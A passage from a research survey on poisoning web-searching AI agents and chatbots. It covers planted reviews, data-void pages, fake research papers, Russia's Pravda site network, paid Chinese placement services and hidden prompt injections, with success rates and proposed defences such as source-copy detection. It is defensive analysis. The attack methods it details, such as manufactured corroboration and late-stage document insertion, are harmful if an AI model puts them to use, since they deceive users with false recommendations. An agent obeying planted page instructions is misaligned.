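The topic also made a large difference. STORM's reports named a fake roadside-assistance service whenever STORM received the sentence about it, but they never named the fake cryptocurrency. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the attacker had almost no pages to target, because hardly any user-generated page came up more than once.

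Snippets favour the attacker because the planted words make up about a third of the text. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, and the researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three of them, so the planted text was at most 4% of everything the agent retrieved. In runs where the agents received the planted text, they still named the product in their reports 30–53% of the time, 9 to 12 percentage points below the matching figures for snippets.

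Zhang and colleagues also altered every result that came from one chosen section of a site, such as a subreddit (a forum within Reddit). STORM received planted text in 90% of these runs, and 51% of all its reports named the product, the highest overall rate in the experiment. An agent in this position may find the same recommendation in several threads without leaving reddit.com, so a notice triggered by moving between domains would never appear.

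Other simple filters did no better. The planted sentences were slightly more fluent than real posts, so a filter that removed awkward text would have removed the real posts first. Hiding all user-generated content from the agent stops the attack, but it also hides real customers' accounts of their experience.

The researchers did not attack any commercial agent, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web. They measured only how often two commercial agents cited user-generated content when answering the same 176 questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research did so in 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1%) and OpenAI's Deep Research in 3 of 748 (0.4%). OpenAI's low figure doesn't show that its agent is safe, because an agent can use a page without citing it.

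After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a forum on medical supplements reported that people were already trying to plant text there for AI systems to find. In response, Zhang and colleagues tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such forums, with an attacker trying to make it recommend a compound that does not exist. The agent received the planted text for 21.5% of the questions, and its report named the compound for 10%. The experiment did not cover moderation, and a comment that a moderator deletes within an hour may never reach a search engine.

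### Questions that only the attacker has answered

WARP relies on the position of an established page, but in a data void an attacker can succeed with a new page because nothing competes with it. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this on the live web in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 false but harmless claims, checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about each, and published one page per claim. The claims followed five strategies that earlier researchers had described for ordinary search engines.

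| Strategy | What the attacker does | Example from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Attaches a false detail to a recent event | Small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red |
| New term | Coins a phrase and defines it | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", where nobody may use tracking or automated decisions |
| Outdated term | Gives a forgotten phrase a new meaning | "Heart balm actions", once lawsuits over emotional harm, become claims for pregnant women's emotional security |
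| Fragmented concept | Renames something familiar | "Dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication |
| Problematic query | Supplies evidence for a loaded question | Governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside |

The researchers assumed that the user had already come across the claim, perhaps in a parents' forum or a chat group, and was now looking it up. Every question therefore contained the attacker's term or premise. The results apply to someone who asks what heart balm actions are, but give no estimate for someone who asks a general question about pregnancy and the law.

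The researchers published each page at one of three kinds of address. High-visibility pages were on a domain more than six years old that Google already indexed. Medium-visibility pages were on new GitHub Pages addresses, which the researchers submitted to Google by hand. Low-visibility pages were on similar addresses that nobody submitted. After 25 days, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro neutral, excited and sceptical versions of each question, and collected 504 responses.

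Guerra and colleagues' attack succeeded in 31% of responses. Low-visibility pages never succeeded, and without them the rate was 42%. On the old domain, the rate was 78% for Gemini, 52% for Sonar Pro and 38% for ChatGPT. On the new addresses they had submitted to Google, it was 14% for Gemini, 30% for Sonar Pro and 43% for ChatGPT. So an attacker does not need an old domain, though it helped a great deal with Gemini. No platform had cited Liu and colleagues' self-hosted pages after a week. Guerra and colleagues may have done better because they waited longer or submitted their pages manually.

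These rates overstate how often the systems endorsed the page's claim. A response counted as a success if it cited the page, used its content or only listed its address, even if it also warned the user that no other source supported the claim. Of the 149 responses that cited or used a page, 40 included a warning or expressed doubt. The other 109, or 22% of all responses, passed on the attacker's material without any caution, which is the experiment's closest measure of an endorsement rate.

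The attack succeeded about as often after a sceptical question (28%) as after a neutral one (31%). But among responses that used or cited a page, 41% included a warning after a sceptical question, compared with 16% after a neutral one. Users who express no doubt are therefore the least likely to be told that the claim has only one source.

Breaking news was the most successful strategy, and problematic queries were the least successful. Guerra and colleagues suggest that recent pages have an advantage after an event and that loaded questions may make the systems more careful, but did not test either explanation. A claim that attached a story about acrylic nails to the Epstein case, which news outlets had covered heavily, succeeded in only one of nine responses, while the airshow claim succeeded in eight of nine. The comparison weakly suggests that competing coverage makes a planted claim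 less likely to succeed, though the airshow page was also on a different kind of address.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company Zscaler found a site with a misspelt address that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Zscaler ran its own agent against the site with 26 different models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real DeBank. When Zscaler also supplied the genuine site, all 26 rejected the fake. The page also contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank, so the test mixes a false claim with an instruction injection. It still suggests that giving an agent the real address is an easy defence against imitations of well-known services. This defence is not available for an invented product like the Apollo-9 wristband, which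 has no genuine site.

### When the true pages are within reach

A genuine page helps only if the agent compares it with the planted one. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether agents do this. They had GPT-5 generate four imaginary worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote 587 questions about them. Because the people, laws and studies in these worlds were invented, a model could not answer from memory. They also removed any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts. An agent could search for and read any number of articles within a limit of 100 rounds.

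In the attacked condition, the software put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. The article was tailored to the question and contained made-up statistics, studies or quotations. Several other articles supported the truth, while the false claim usually appeared only in the planted one. An agent that compared sources would therefore have found more support for the truth than for the false claim.

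GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% when one false article was planted. Among older OpenAI models, o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1 from 39.0% to 8.4%, and GPT-4o from 27.2% to 3.8%. The models remained confident in their wrong answers. They also hardly searched more. GPT-5, for example, used the search and reading tools 6.6 times per question with the false article and 6.5 times without it. People using the same search tool, without knowing whether the false article was present, scored 93% with it and 98% without it. The group was small and answered questions from only one world, so their scores mainly show that the questions were answerable.

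This is the clearest case in which a search for false agreement would be useless, because the attacker didn't try to fake any and the agents ignored the real agreement available to them. The result is limited mainly because the models are now old and Shah and Ozgur tested the false article only in the top position. They suspect that models trust the top result too much, but that explanation fits poorly with later experiments. Position made no clear difference in SearchGEO and almost none in another test of deep-research agents.

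Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. They wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and produced documents that argued for it. They then added these documents to the material that two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, could retrieve alongside genuine search results. They ran each agent with three different models. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent's report endorsed the false conclusion, so the measure is close to SearchGEO's. No reports endorsed the false conclusion without planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one.

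The average success rate hardly depended on whether the documents appeared at the front of the search results (66.2%), throughout them (65.5%) or at the back (64.5%). The documents' appearance mattered more. With the usual three documents per task, those in the form of research papers succeeded 61% of the time, blog posts 53%, news articles 44% and social-media posts 37.5%. Papers that appeared to come from a prestigious institution succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 46% for papers from an obscure one. An attacker can easily imitate the form of a paper, though getting a fake paper into real search results may be harder than posting a comment on Reddit.

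Timing had the largest effect. False material succeeded in 40.5% of tasks when it entered before the research began, 44.2% when it entered partway through, and 85.5% when it entered just before the agent wrote its final report. By that last stage, the agent has no searches left in which it might find evidence against the false material.

Five models with access to search checked every document, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that all five classified as misleading. This removed the most convincing fakes, which makes the adoption rate more striking. Three of the five models also ran the agents. They could recognise the documents as misleading when that was the whole task, but evidently failed to make the same check during a long research task.

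The researchers told DeerFlow to treat everything it retrieved as unverified until it found a primary source or independent evidence. This cut the attack's success rate from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim instead brought the rate down to 20–58%. Using both methods gave 15–62%, and with the model Intern-S1-Pro the combination did slightly worse than either method alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated material, so it could find the planted documents again and accept them as confirmation.

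### What further pages add

Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of planted documents from one to five. Each came from a different invented institution, so together they amounted to manufactured corroboration. On the two open-source agents, the attack's average success rate was 54.7% with one document, 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three, 60.3% with four and 58.3% with five. The first document accounted for nearly all of the effect. Gemini Deep Research, by contrast, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of tasks with one document and 54% with three, after which the rate levelled off.

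In SearchGEO, the rate for Gemini 3 Flash also roughly doubled with three pages instead of one. Google's models may respond more strongly to agreement than others, but two experiments are weak evidence for this. Gemini Deep Research also received the documents differently, through a feature for a user's own files, because the researchers could not alter its searches.

Sometimes the further pages appear without more work by the attacker. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated small groups of agents that exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a shared collection of web pages. In the standard set-up, a fabricator agent promoted a false claim to five honest agents for ten rounds. The fabricator published an article every round, and so did each honest agent that had accepted the claim.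 Other agents could then find those articles and mistake them for independent evidence.

The ten models accepted 0% to 9% of the claims when asked about them directly, with no messages or search results. At the end of the simulation, the honest agents accepted 34% to 96% of them, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Removing the fabricator halfway through hardly changed the outcome for the two models tested this way, because its articles and the other agents' memories remained. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents published nothing, so the effect did not require their articles.

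In a group with five honest agents, increasing the number of fabricators from one to five raised acceptance only from 84.4% to 88.5%. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of a single page, because even a lone fabricator had published several articles and sent several messages by the end.

When the researchers also labelled all the genuine pages as official, acceptance fell only from 84.4% to 83.4%. None of those pages mentioned the invented subject, so the labels gave the agent no reason to reject the claim. A notice about domains could fail in the same way in a data void. Sending every honest agent a correction of the specific claim reduced acceptance to 27.8%, but somebody first has to know that the claim is false.

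The experiments suggest that further pages can help an attacker in two ways. They raise the chance that the agent reads at least one of them, which was their main benefit on STORM and OmniThink. Exact copies can do this as well as carefully varied pages, and the effect doesn't depend on the agent detecting that they agree. Further pages can also lead a model to accept a planted claim that it didn't accept after reading one page, but they have to look independent to do this. The steep rise on Gemini 3 Flash, where repeating the same page had little effect, is the best example.

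One page is enough when the agent is sure to find it and nothing makes the agent doubt it. The agent may have no other pages to compare it with, as in a data void, or may fail to compare them, as in the Synthetic Web. The agent is also more likely to accept a lone page that resembles a research paper or makes an ordinary claim, such as a restaurant tip. A defence that detects copies or common ownership would not prevent any of these failures.

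Requiring the agent to find independent support before it repeats a claim that only one page makes would have kept Sol Azteca out of the report. It would also wrongly exclude a real restaurant that opened last week and has one review. The requirement would also give an attacker who could have stopped at one page a reason to plant another.

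## Real networks of sites that repeat planted claims

Some operators already publish the same claims on many sites at once. The best-documented example is the Pravda network, a group of automated news sites that spread pro-Russian material in several languages. In February 2024 VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, showed that 193 of these sites were part of one network. Chinese marketing firms sell a similar service, but they place their articles on other people's sites, where most of VIGINUM's methods would find nothing.

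### How VIGINUM traced the Pravda network

The investigation in VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) began with one French-language site, pravda-fr.com. Four sites with matching names were aimed at readers of German, Polish, Spanish and English. All five had the same page code, design, sections and outgoing links. They also resembled 41 sites named after Ukrainian towns, such as kherson-news.ru, all of which had the letters "ZOV" in their code. All 46 sites used the same favicon, the small icon that a browser shows beside a page's title. Investigators can search the web for other sites that use the same file.

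The sites' hosting gave firmer evidence. The 41 town sites used three IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet), all beginning with 178.21.15. VIGINUM sent a request for pravda-fr.com to all 255 addresses in that range and found the site at one of them, which also served its four sister sites. VIGINUM then used the network's addresses to find another 147 sites, some dating from 2013.

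VIGINUM adds that the Pravda sites and the town sites were on the same autonomous system, a part of the internet run by a single organisation, in this case the hosting company Reg.ru. This adds little to the evidence from their neighbouring IP addresses, because such addresses nearly always belong to the same autonomous system. An agent that scored the two facts as separate signs of common control would largely be counting the same evidence twice.

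The operator registered four of the five Pravda domains on 24 June 2023. Earlier batches were larger. According to the second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), someone registered 25 sites less than three minutes apart on 2 December 2013, and another 30 within a few minutes on 29 November 2018. Old copies of some sites carried the logo of TigerWeb, a web-development company in Crimea. TigerWeb also built sites for catering, sports, medical and transport businesses, and VIGINUM suspects that it ran the news sites for an unknown client.

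The five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months, an average of about 340 a day each. The English site's channel on Telegram, a messaging service, posted almost as often between 1 and 6 in the morning as during the rest of the day. Software copied all of this material from other Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translated it. In one French article, it translated the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "the Column". A simple comparison of wording would not match a Russian original with its French translation, but pravda-fr.com listed its source at the bottom of each article. An agent that read this line would have known that the article and its original were one source.

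VIGINUM's investigators had months to follow leads and discard coincidences. An agent has seconds, and would have to rely on simpler checks.

| Signal | What an agent could check | What hiding it would cost | Innocent sites that share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hosting | Whether the sites' IP addresses match or are close together | Little: a separate host for each site, or a proxy service that conceals the server | Unrelated customers of the same host or proxy service |
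| Page template | Whether code, icons and outgoing links match | Little for a few sites, more for hundreds | Users of a popular template, local papers in one group, clients of one web designer |
| Registration | Creation dates in public domain records | Little: registering the names weeks apart, or buying old ones | A company that registers its name in several countries at once |
| Timing and volume | How many articles each site publishes, and when | No money, but slower publication and fewer subjects covered | News agencies and aggregators |
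| Republished text | Source lines, and matching text after translation | Nothing to delete a source line, more to rewrite every article | Newspapers that print agency reports |

*The signals come from VIGINUM. The checks, costs and innocent cases are inferences from how people usually build and run websites.*

An attacker who needs only three pages could hide all of these signals cheaply by renting three hosts, using three designs and registering the domains a month apart. The operator of 193 sites would have to do the same for each one and rewrite hundreds of articles a day. Checks on infrastructure are therefore more useful against bulk publishing than against the small, varied sets of pages that worked in SearchGEO.

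A match between two sites doesn't show that their claims are false. An agent that rejected every site built like TigerWeb's could reject a genuine caterer's site. Counting the matching sites as one source for a disputed claim would do less harm, although it would still undervalue two newspapers in the same group whose reporters had checked a story separately.

A list of known sites would help only for a while. According to EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU*, the network expanded significantly within weeks of VIGINUM's report. A year later, DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) put its size at several hundred sites.

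The network's material also reaches sites it does not own. VIGINUM found that a Wikipedia editor had cited two pravda-fr.com articles in a French entry about a naval operation in the Red Sea, one day after the entry was created. Contributors continued to cite the network, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. Wikipedia shares no server, template or registration date with the Pravda sites, so an agent could discover the connection only by following the citation.

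### What the chatbot audits measured

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. Its analysts Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and reported a rate of 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*.

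The audits used different questions. NewsGuard tested chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. Alyukov and colleagues wrote 13 yes-or-no questions. Five came from NewsGuard's report, such as whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. Three were about well-known claims that the mainstream press had debunked, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five were about details that only the Pravda sites had published, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological-weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers put each question to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

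| Audit | Chatbots | Questions about | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 false claims | Repeating the false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, tested April 2025 | 4 | Pro-Russian false claims, in 13 questions | Confirming the false claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, May 2025 | 10 | Claims from the network | Repeating the false claim or failing to respond | 24% |

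The May figure comes from NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). It is lower than the March figure even though it also counts failures to respond, but the two audits may have used different claims.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions or its rules for classifying answers, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers even though they flagged the claim as disinformation. The choice of claims alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Even if all 21 false answers in their audit had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the false-answer rate on those questions would have been 13%. Wording may explain more, since a plain yes-or-no question does little to steer a chatbot towards accepting the claim.

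NewsGuard's report may also have changed what the chatbots could find. It had been public for six weeks when Alyukov and colleagues ran their test, so a search could return coverage that identified the claims as false. In an informal check that UTS (2025) published in November, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims from NewsGuard's report and linked to fact-checkers.

Alyukov and colleagues also found that only 34 answers cited a Pravda site, and four of those used it to support the false claim. Copilot gave 28 of the 34, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. Yet Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers. It may have used Pravda pages without citing them, or it may have guessed.

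None of the 34 citations came from the three questions about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network because of data voids, not because its operator has manipulated them. They argue that an operator who wanted to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda sites copy everything. But copying everything also fills data voids, without anyone choosing them. VIGINUM had seen this on Google, where pravda-fr.com did not rank highly for "France Ukraine" but came top for "leader palestine syndicate". Lawfare also treats data voids as something a disinformation campaign can exploit. The audit is better evidence of when chatbots cite the network than of what the operator intends.

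The researchers also doubt that the chatbots invented their false answers, because several chatbots gave the same ones. Such agreement is weak evidence when a question can only be answered yes or no, since two chatbots that guess will often give the same answer.

A notice that an agent has moved to a new domain would be a poor guide to the network's pages. It would appear when the agent moved from pravda-fr.com to pravda-en.com, but not when it moved between nato.news-pravda.com and usa.news-pravda.com, which share the registrable domain news-pravda.com.

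Neither audit recorded how many of the network's pages a chatbot had read, so neither can show whether agreement between the sites made a claim more persuasive. Both also tested chatbots from early 2025, and developers have since replaced the models.

### Praise for sale

CCTV's investigation of the invented Apollo-9 wristband had two stages, which later summaries tend to merge. CCTV's own account, in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, describes both. An insider first used the program Liqing to publish two articles through self-publishing accounts. Two hours later, he asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9 by name. Relying on just one of the articles, the chatbot repeated the invented specifications and recommended the wristband for older users.

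The insider then said that it worked best to publish many articles written from different angles, so that a model could cross-check them. Over three days he published 11 more: eight "expert reviews", two industry rankings and one user review. When he asked for a health wristband without naming a brand, two chatbots recommended the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

The number of articles and the type of question changed together, so the demonstration can't show that the general question needed the extra articles. CCTV does not say how many sites carried the articles, and TechRepublic's *How a Fake Fitness Tracker Became an AI ‘Top Pick’* points out that CCTV did not name the chatbots. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected and that Alibaba said such techniques did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen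 model. Alibaba's statement could be true even if Qwen had recommended the wristband, because the attack changes the pages a model reads, not the model itself.

Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026) describes a journalist who invented a smart cup whose brand name sounds like "all fake" in Chinese. Several chatbots recommended it within hours, and the answers included a made-up online price.

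Sellers openly sell manufactured corroboration. One told CCTV that the aim was to supply a complete chain of evidence, so that a model would believe the claim after comparing several sources. Three-month subscriptions cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project. Huanqiu's *AI大模型遭“投毒”?* quotes the head of the firm behind Liqing as saying that some websites publish hundreds of paid articles a day for a few tens of yuan each. At that price, 11 articles would cost a few hundred yuan. These are salesmen's statements, and a seller's promise of a top-three position is not evidence that the method works reliably.

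Paid placement defeats most of the checks that exposed the Pravda network. The websites belong to different people rather than to the marketer, so they can have different hosts, designs and registration dates. Timing may still reveal the campaign, since 11 articles about an unknown wristband appeared in three days. But an honest manufacturer that sends samples to reviewers before a launch can produce the same burst.

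Invented details that appear on several sites are a better clue that the sites are connected. The blog post *AI Search Is Being Infiltrated by Content Farms* describes a shopper who searched for wool dryer balls and found differently worded articles with almost the same citations, including a University of Wisconsin study that did not exist. Separate writers could have copied the citation from the same chatbot, however, and the story is a single anecdote on a personal site. An agent could still check automatically whether a cited study exists.

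### What scans for commands miss

In April 2026 Google and the security company Forcepoint published the results of separate searches of the web for instruction injections. Google used Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2–3 billion pages a month. It searched for known patterns of commands, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek. Google explains that false alarms were common because many research papers and security articles quote such commands.

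Google found pranks, attempts to influence search results and some malicious commands, including ones to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most authors seemed to be individuals experimenting or playing pranks, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

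Forcepoint searched for phrases such as "If you are an LLM", and Sewani presents ten of the results in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment. The same command templates appeared on several domains, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools, but separate pranksters copying a published example could produce the same pattern. Neither company found a sophisticated coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

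That finding applies only to commands. Both searches could miss the Apollo-9 articles, because a false review doesn't need to contain instructions to an AI system. They could also miss the Pravda network's articles, although one operator ran hundreds of sites. Google also left out social media, where an attacker can post false reviews without owning a site. Attackers have good reason to prefer false claims to hidden commands, which almost never worked in SearchGEO.

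VIGINUM began with one suspicious site and worked outwards. A search for planted assertions would have to start without such a lead. The searcher would have to group billions of pages by what they claim, then separate planted agreement from agreement that comes from agency reports, product launches and facts that many people have correctly reported.

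## The news-copying study and the detection of shared origins

News outlets constantly copy one another for honest reasons, so a defence against planted agreement must also handle ordinary repetition. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Abdelkader Metales, Miriam Grabenheinrich and Aicha Metales measured how common copying is and tested whether language models wrongly treat it as confirmation. They also built detectors to remove copies before a model reads them. They study a model that keeps learning from the news, with a second model, the judge, approving each claim before the first learns it. Much like a browsing agent, the judge reads several reports of a claim and decides whether to accept it.

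### How much news is copied

The researchers ran text-comparison software on 200,000 English-language articles that 6,877 outlets had published between 2017 and 2019. The software found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so left out many near-copies. Of the 12,243 groups of matching articles, 7,550 involved two outlets and only 165 involved more than ten.

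The researchers labelled 150 matched pairs of articles to find out why they matched. In 52 pairs, both outlets carried the same news-agency story. Another 40 pairs came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were licensed material such as columns, 8 reproduced a press release and 1 was a republished article. The other 27 were false matches caused by login pages, paywall notices and other standard text. Agency stories made up less than half of the real copying, and an AI agent that looked only for a news agency's name would miss the rest.

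An AI assistant that could see the software's similarity scores drafted these labels. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs, including some that the software had not matched, without seeing the drafts. They agreed with each other on whether there was real copying in all 100 pairs, but on the exact label in only 84. The overall rate of real copying is therefore more certain than the breakdown by type.

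All these kinds of copying are ordinary business practice, so an agent that treated copying as a sign of deceit would wrongly suspect many honest newspapers. However, the labels don't record whether the stories were true, and an interested party can easily use a press release to put one claim into several papers.

### What three reprints do to a model's judgement

Metales and colleagues then gave four judges claims about invented people, for example that Ta Tasken was born in Lima. Each report was a single sentence attributed to an invented outlet, and the judge answered true or false. No model could know anything about these people, and without a report the judges accepted at most 1% of the false claims.

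| Judge | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, with a note that they share a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

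*Share of false claims about invented people that each judge accepted. Each figure comes from 80 claims and has a margin of error of up to 11 points.*

Three reprints were enough to change both small models' answers. Llama 3.2 switched from false to true on 52 of the 80 claims and never from true to false. The forced choice between true and false does not explain the effect, because when phi4 could also answer "unsure", it still accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies.

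Llama 3.2 was highly sensitive to outlet names and accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. phi4 responded to both the repetition and the number of outlets. A notice that an agent has moved to another domain could therefore make a model like Llama 3.2 more likely to accept a planted claim, although the experiment used outlet names, not web addresses.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% with one report to 76% with three copies, which could be due to chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. Different wording is poor evidence of independence now that rewriting takes almost no effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so further copies could add little.

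With ten identical copies, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4. The experiment does not show that the identical wording caused the drop, although ten outlets printing exactly the same sentence should arouse suspicion. Some of phi4's answers ran out of space before reaching a verdict, and excluding them raises its acceptance rate to 61%. Llama 3.2 also accepted fewer claims when the researchers hid three copies among seven unrelated reports, so a longer prompt alone may have lowered its rate.

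The judges were much harder to persuade about subjects they knew. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of lies that contradicted known facts from 7% to only 24%. Its acceptance of true updates to known facts rose similarly, from 5% to 20%.

All four judges are now old models, but newer agents may still have the weakness. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested ten search agents and found that they became worse at recognising false evidence as the claims became more plausible and better corroborated.

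### Telling the model that reports share a source

A developer who knows that several reports come from one source could tell the model. Metales and colleagues tried this with a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted somewhat fewer claims, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none.

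Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent success is misleading, because with the note it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. Three reprints of one story should count as one report, and a single report without a note had led it to accept the claim 64% of the time. It evidently treated the note as a warning to disregard the reports. When the researchers let it answer "unsure", it gave that answer for every claim, which is more reasonable than calling them all false but still gives the one source no weight.

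A note that mistakes independent reports for copies can therefore do harm. When the researchers described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%, and it would presumably have fallen as far if the reports had been independent. But no judge became significantly more trusting when a note falsely described copies as independent.

For two of the judges, a plain table listing each report's outlet and original source worked better than the note. The table cut acceptance to 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Llama 3.2, while the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1%. Like the note, the table had little effect on phi4, which had an acceptance rate of 88%.

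The agent's own software has to supply such information, because a page's author can lie about where a claim came from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a message's stated source changed how much weight models gave it, even when nothing authenticated that source.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested newer models on a puzzle with an exact answer. The model had to estimate the probability that a hidden number was 1 rather than 0. Two sources each gave three reports about the number, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between errors in reports from the same source, and told the model how strong it was. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports.

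Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly that weight. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them as 2.64 reports, and as 2.91 instead of 1 when the three reports were certain to agree. The strongest current models can therefore discount a shared origin correctly when told how much the reports depend on one another, but an agent on the open web does not have this figure.

Shao and colleagues also told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. Opus 5.5 and Sol obeyed, which made their answers worse whenever the later reports held new information. When the errors were unrelated, their answers went from almost exactly right to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The instruction made Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were unrelated and better when the reports always agreed. A blanket rule to count each source once can therefore make a strong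 model less accurate, even if it helps a weak one.

The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, gives reviewers a subtler rule, which is to link all the reports of one study but keep the useful information from each. Language models do not reliably do this. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave too much credit to several reports of the same trial. It tested in separate conversations whether models could recognise that reports were connected and whether they took the connection into account, and found that models able to recognise it did not always use it.

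### Why experiments on repetition disagree

Chen and colleagues found in SearchGEO that repeating a forged page had little effect on Gemini 3 Flash. This seems to conflict with Llama 3.2's jump from 6% to 71%, but the repeated page had one author and one text, so it resembles the three copies from one outlet more than the copies from three outlets. The copies from one outlet had little or no effect on Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was already close to the maximum. Only phi4 clearly became more likely to accept the claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for varied wording also fits SearchGEO's result for distinct pages.

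The results of Schuster, Gautam and Markert are harder to reconcile with this, because repetition reversed their models' preference for official sources. The researchers showed each of 13 models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person or thing, one from a government body and the other from a social-media user. They then repeated the user's table or added a second user.

| How the social-media claim appeared | Average shift in the models' preference |
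|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one user | 30 points |
| The same table twice, from two users | 34 points |
| One table, with two users named above it | 6 points |

*The shift is the change in the probability of the models' answers, in percentage points, compared with showing the table once from one user.*

Most of the shift came from repeating the text, and naming a second user added little. Yet the 13 models included the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and three copies from one outlet had not swayed the same model in the news-copying study. The tasks probably explain the difference. In the news-copying study, models had to decide whether to believe a claim that nobody disputed, while Schuster's team made them choose between two conflicting claims and measured the probability of each answer. Repetition may lead a model to favour one of two claims without being enough to make it accept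 either.

An instruction that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original preference. Further training worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. This training, combined with an instruction to consider the sources' credibility, reduced the shift from 33 points to 7.

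The result for the single table suggests a simpler remedy. Software would first have to find the copies, then merge them into one entry before the model receives them. The model would then have no repetition to react to, but would still have the information about who published the claim.

### Finding copies by their wording

Metales and colleagues used a standard method for finding near-identical text. It breaks each article into shingles, which are overlapping runs of words, here five words long. The nine-word sentence "The new wristband measures blood sugar without a needle" gives five shingles, from "The new wristband measures blood" to "blood sugar without a needle".

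The software then compares the two sets of shingles by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shingles that appear in both articles divided by the number that appear in either. If a second site changes "needle" to "prick", the two versions share four of six distinct shingles, and the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. If it changes "blood" to "body", every shingle changes, and the similarity is 0. In a long article, one changed word affects only five shingles out of hundreds, but a thorough rewrite can change nearly all of them.

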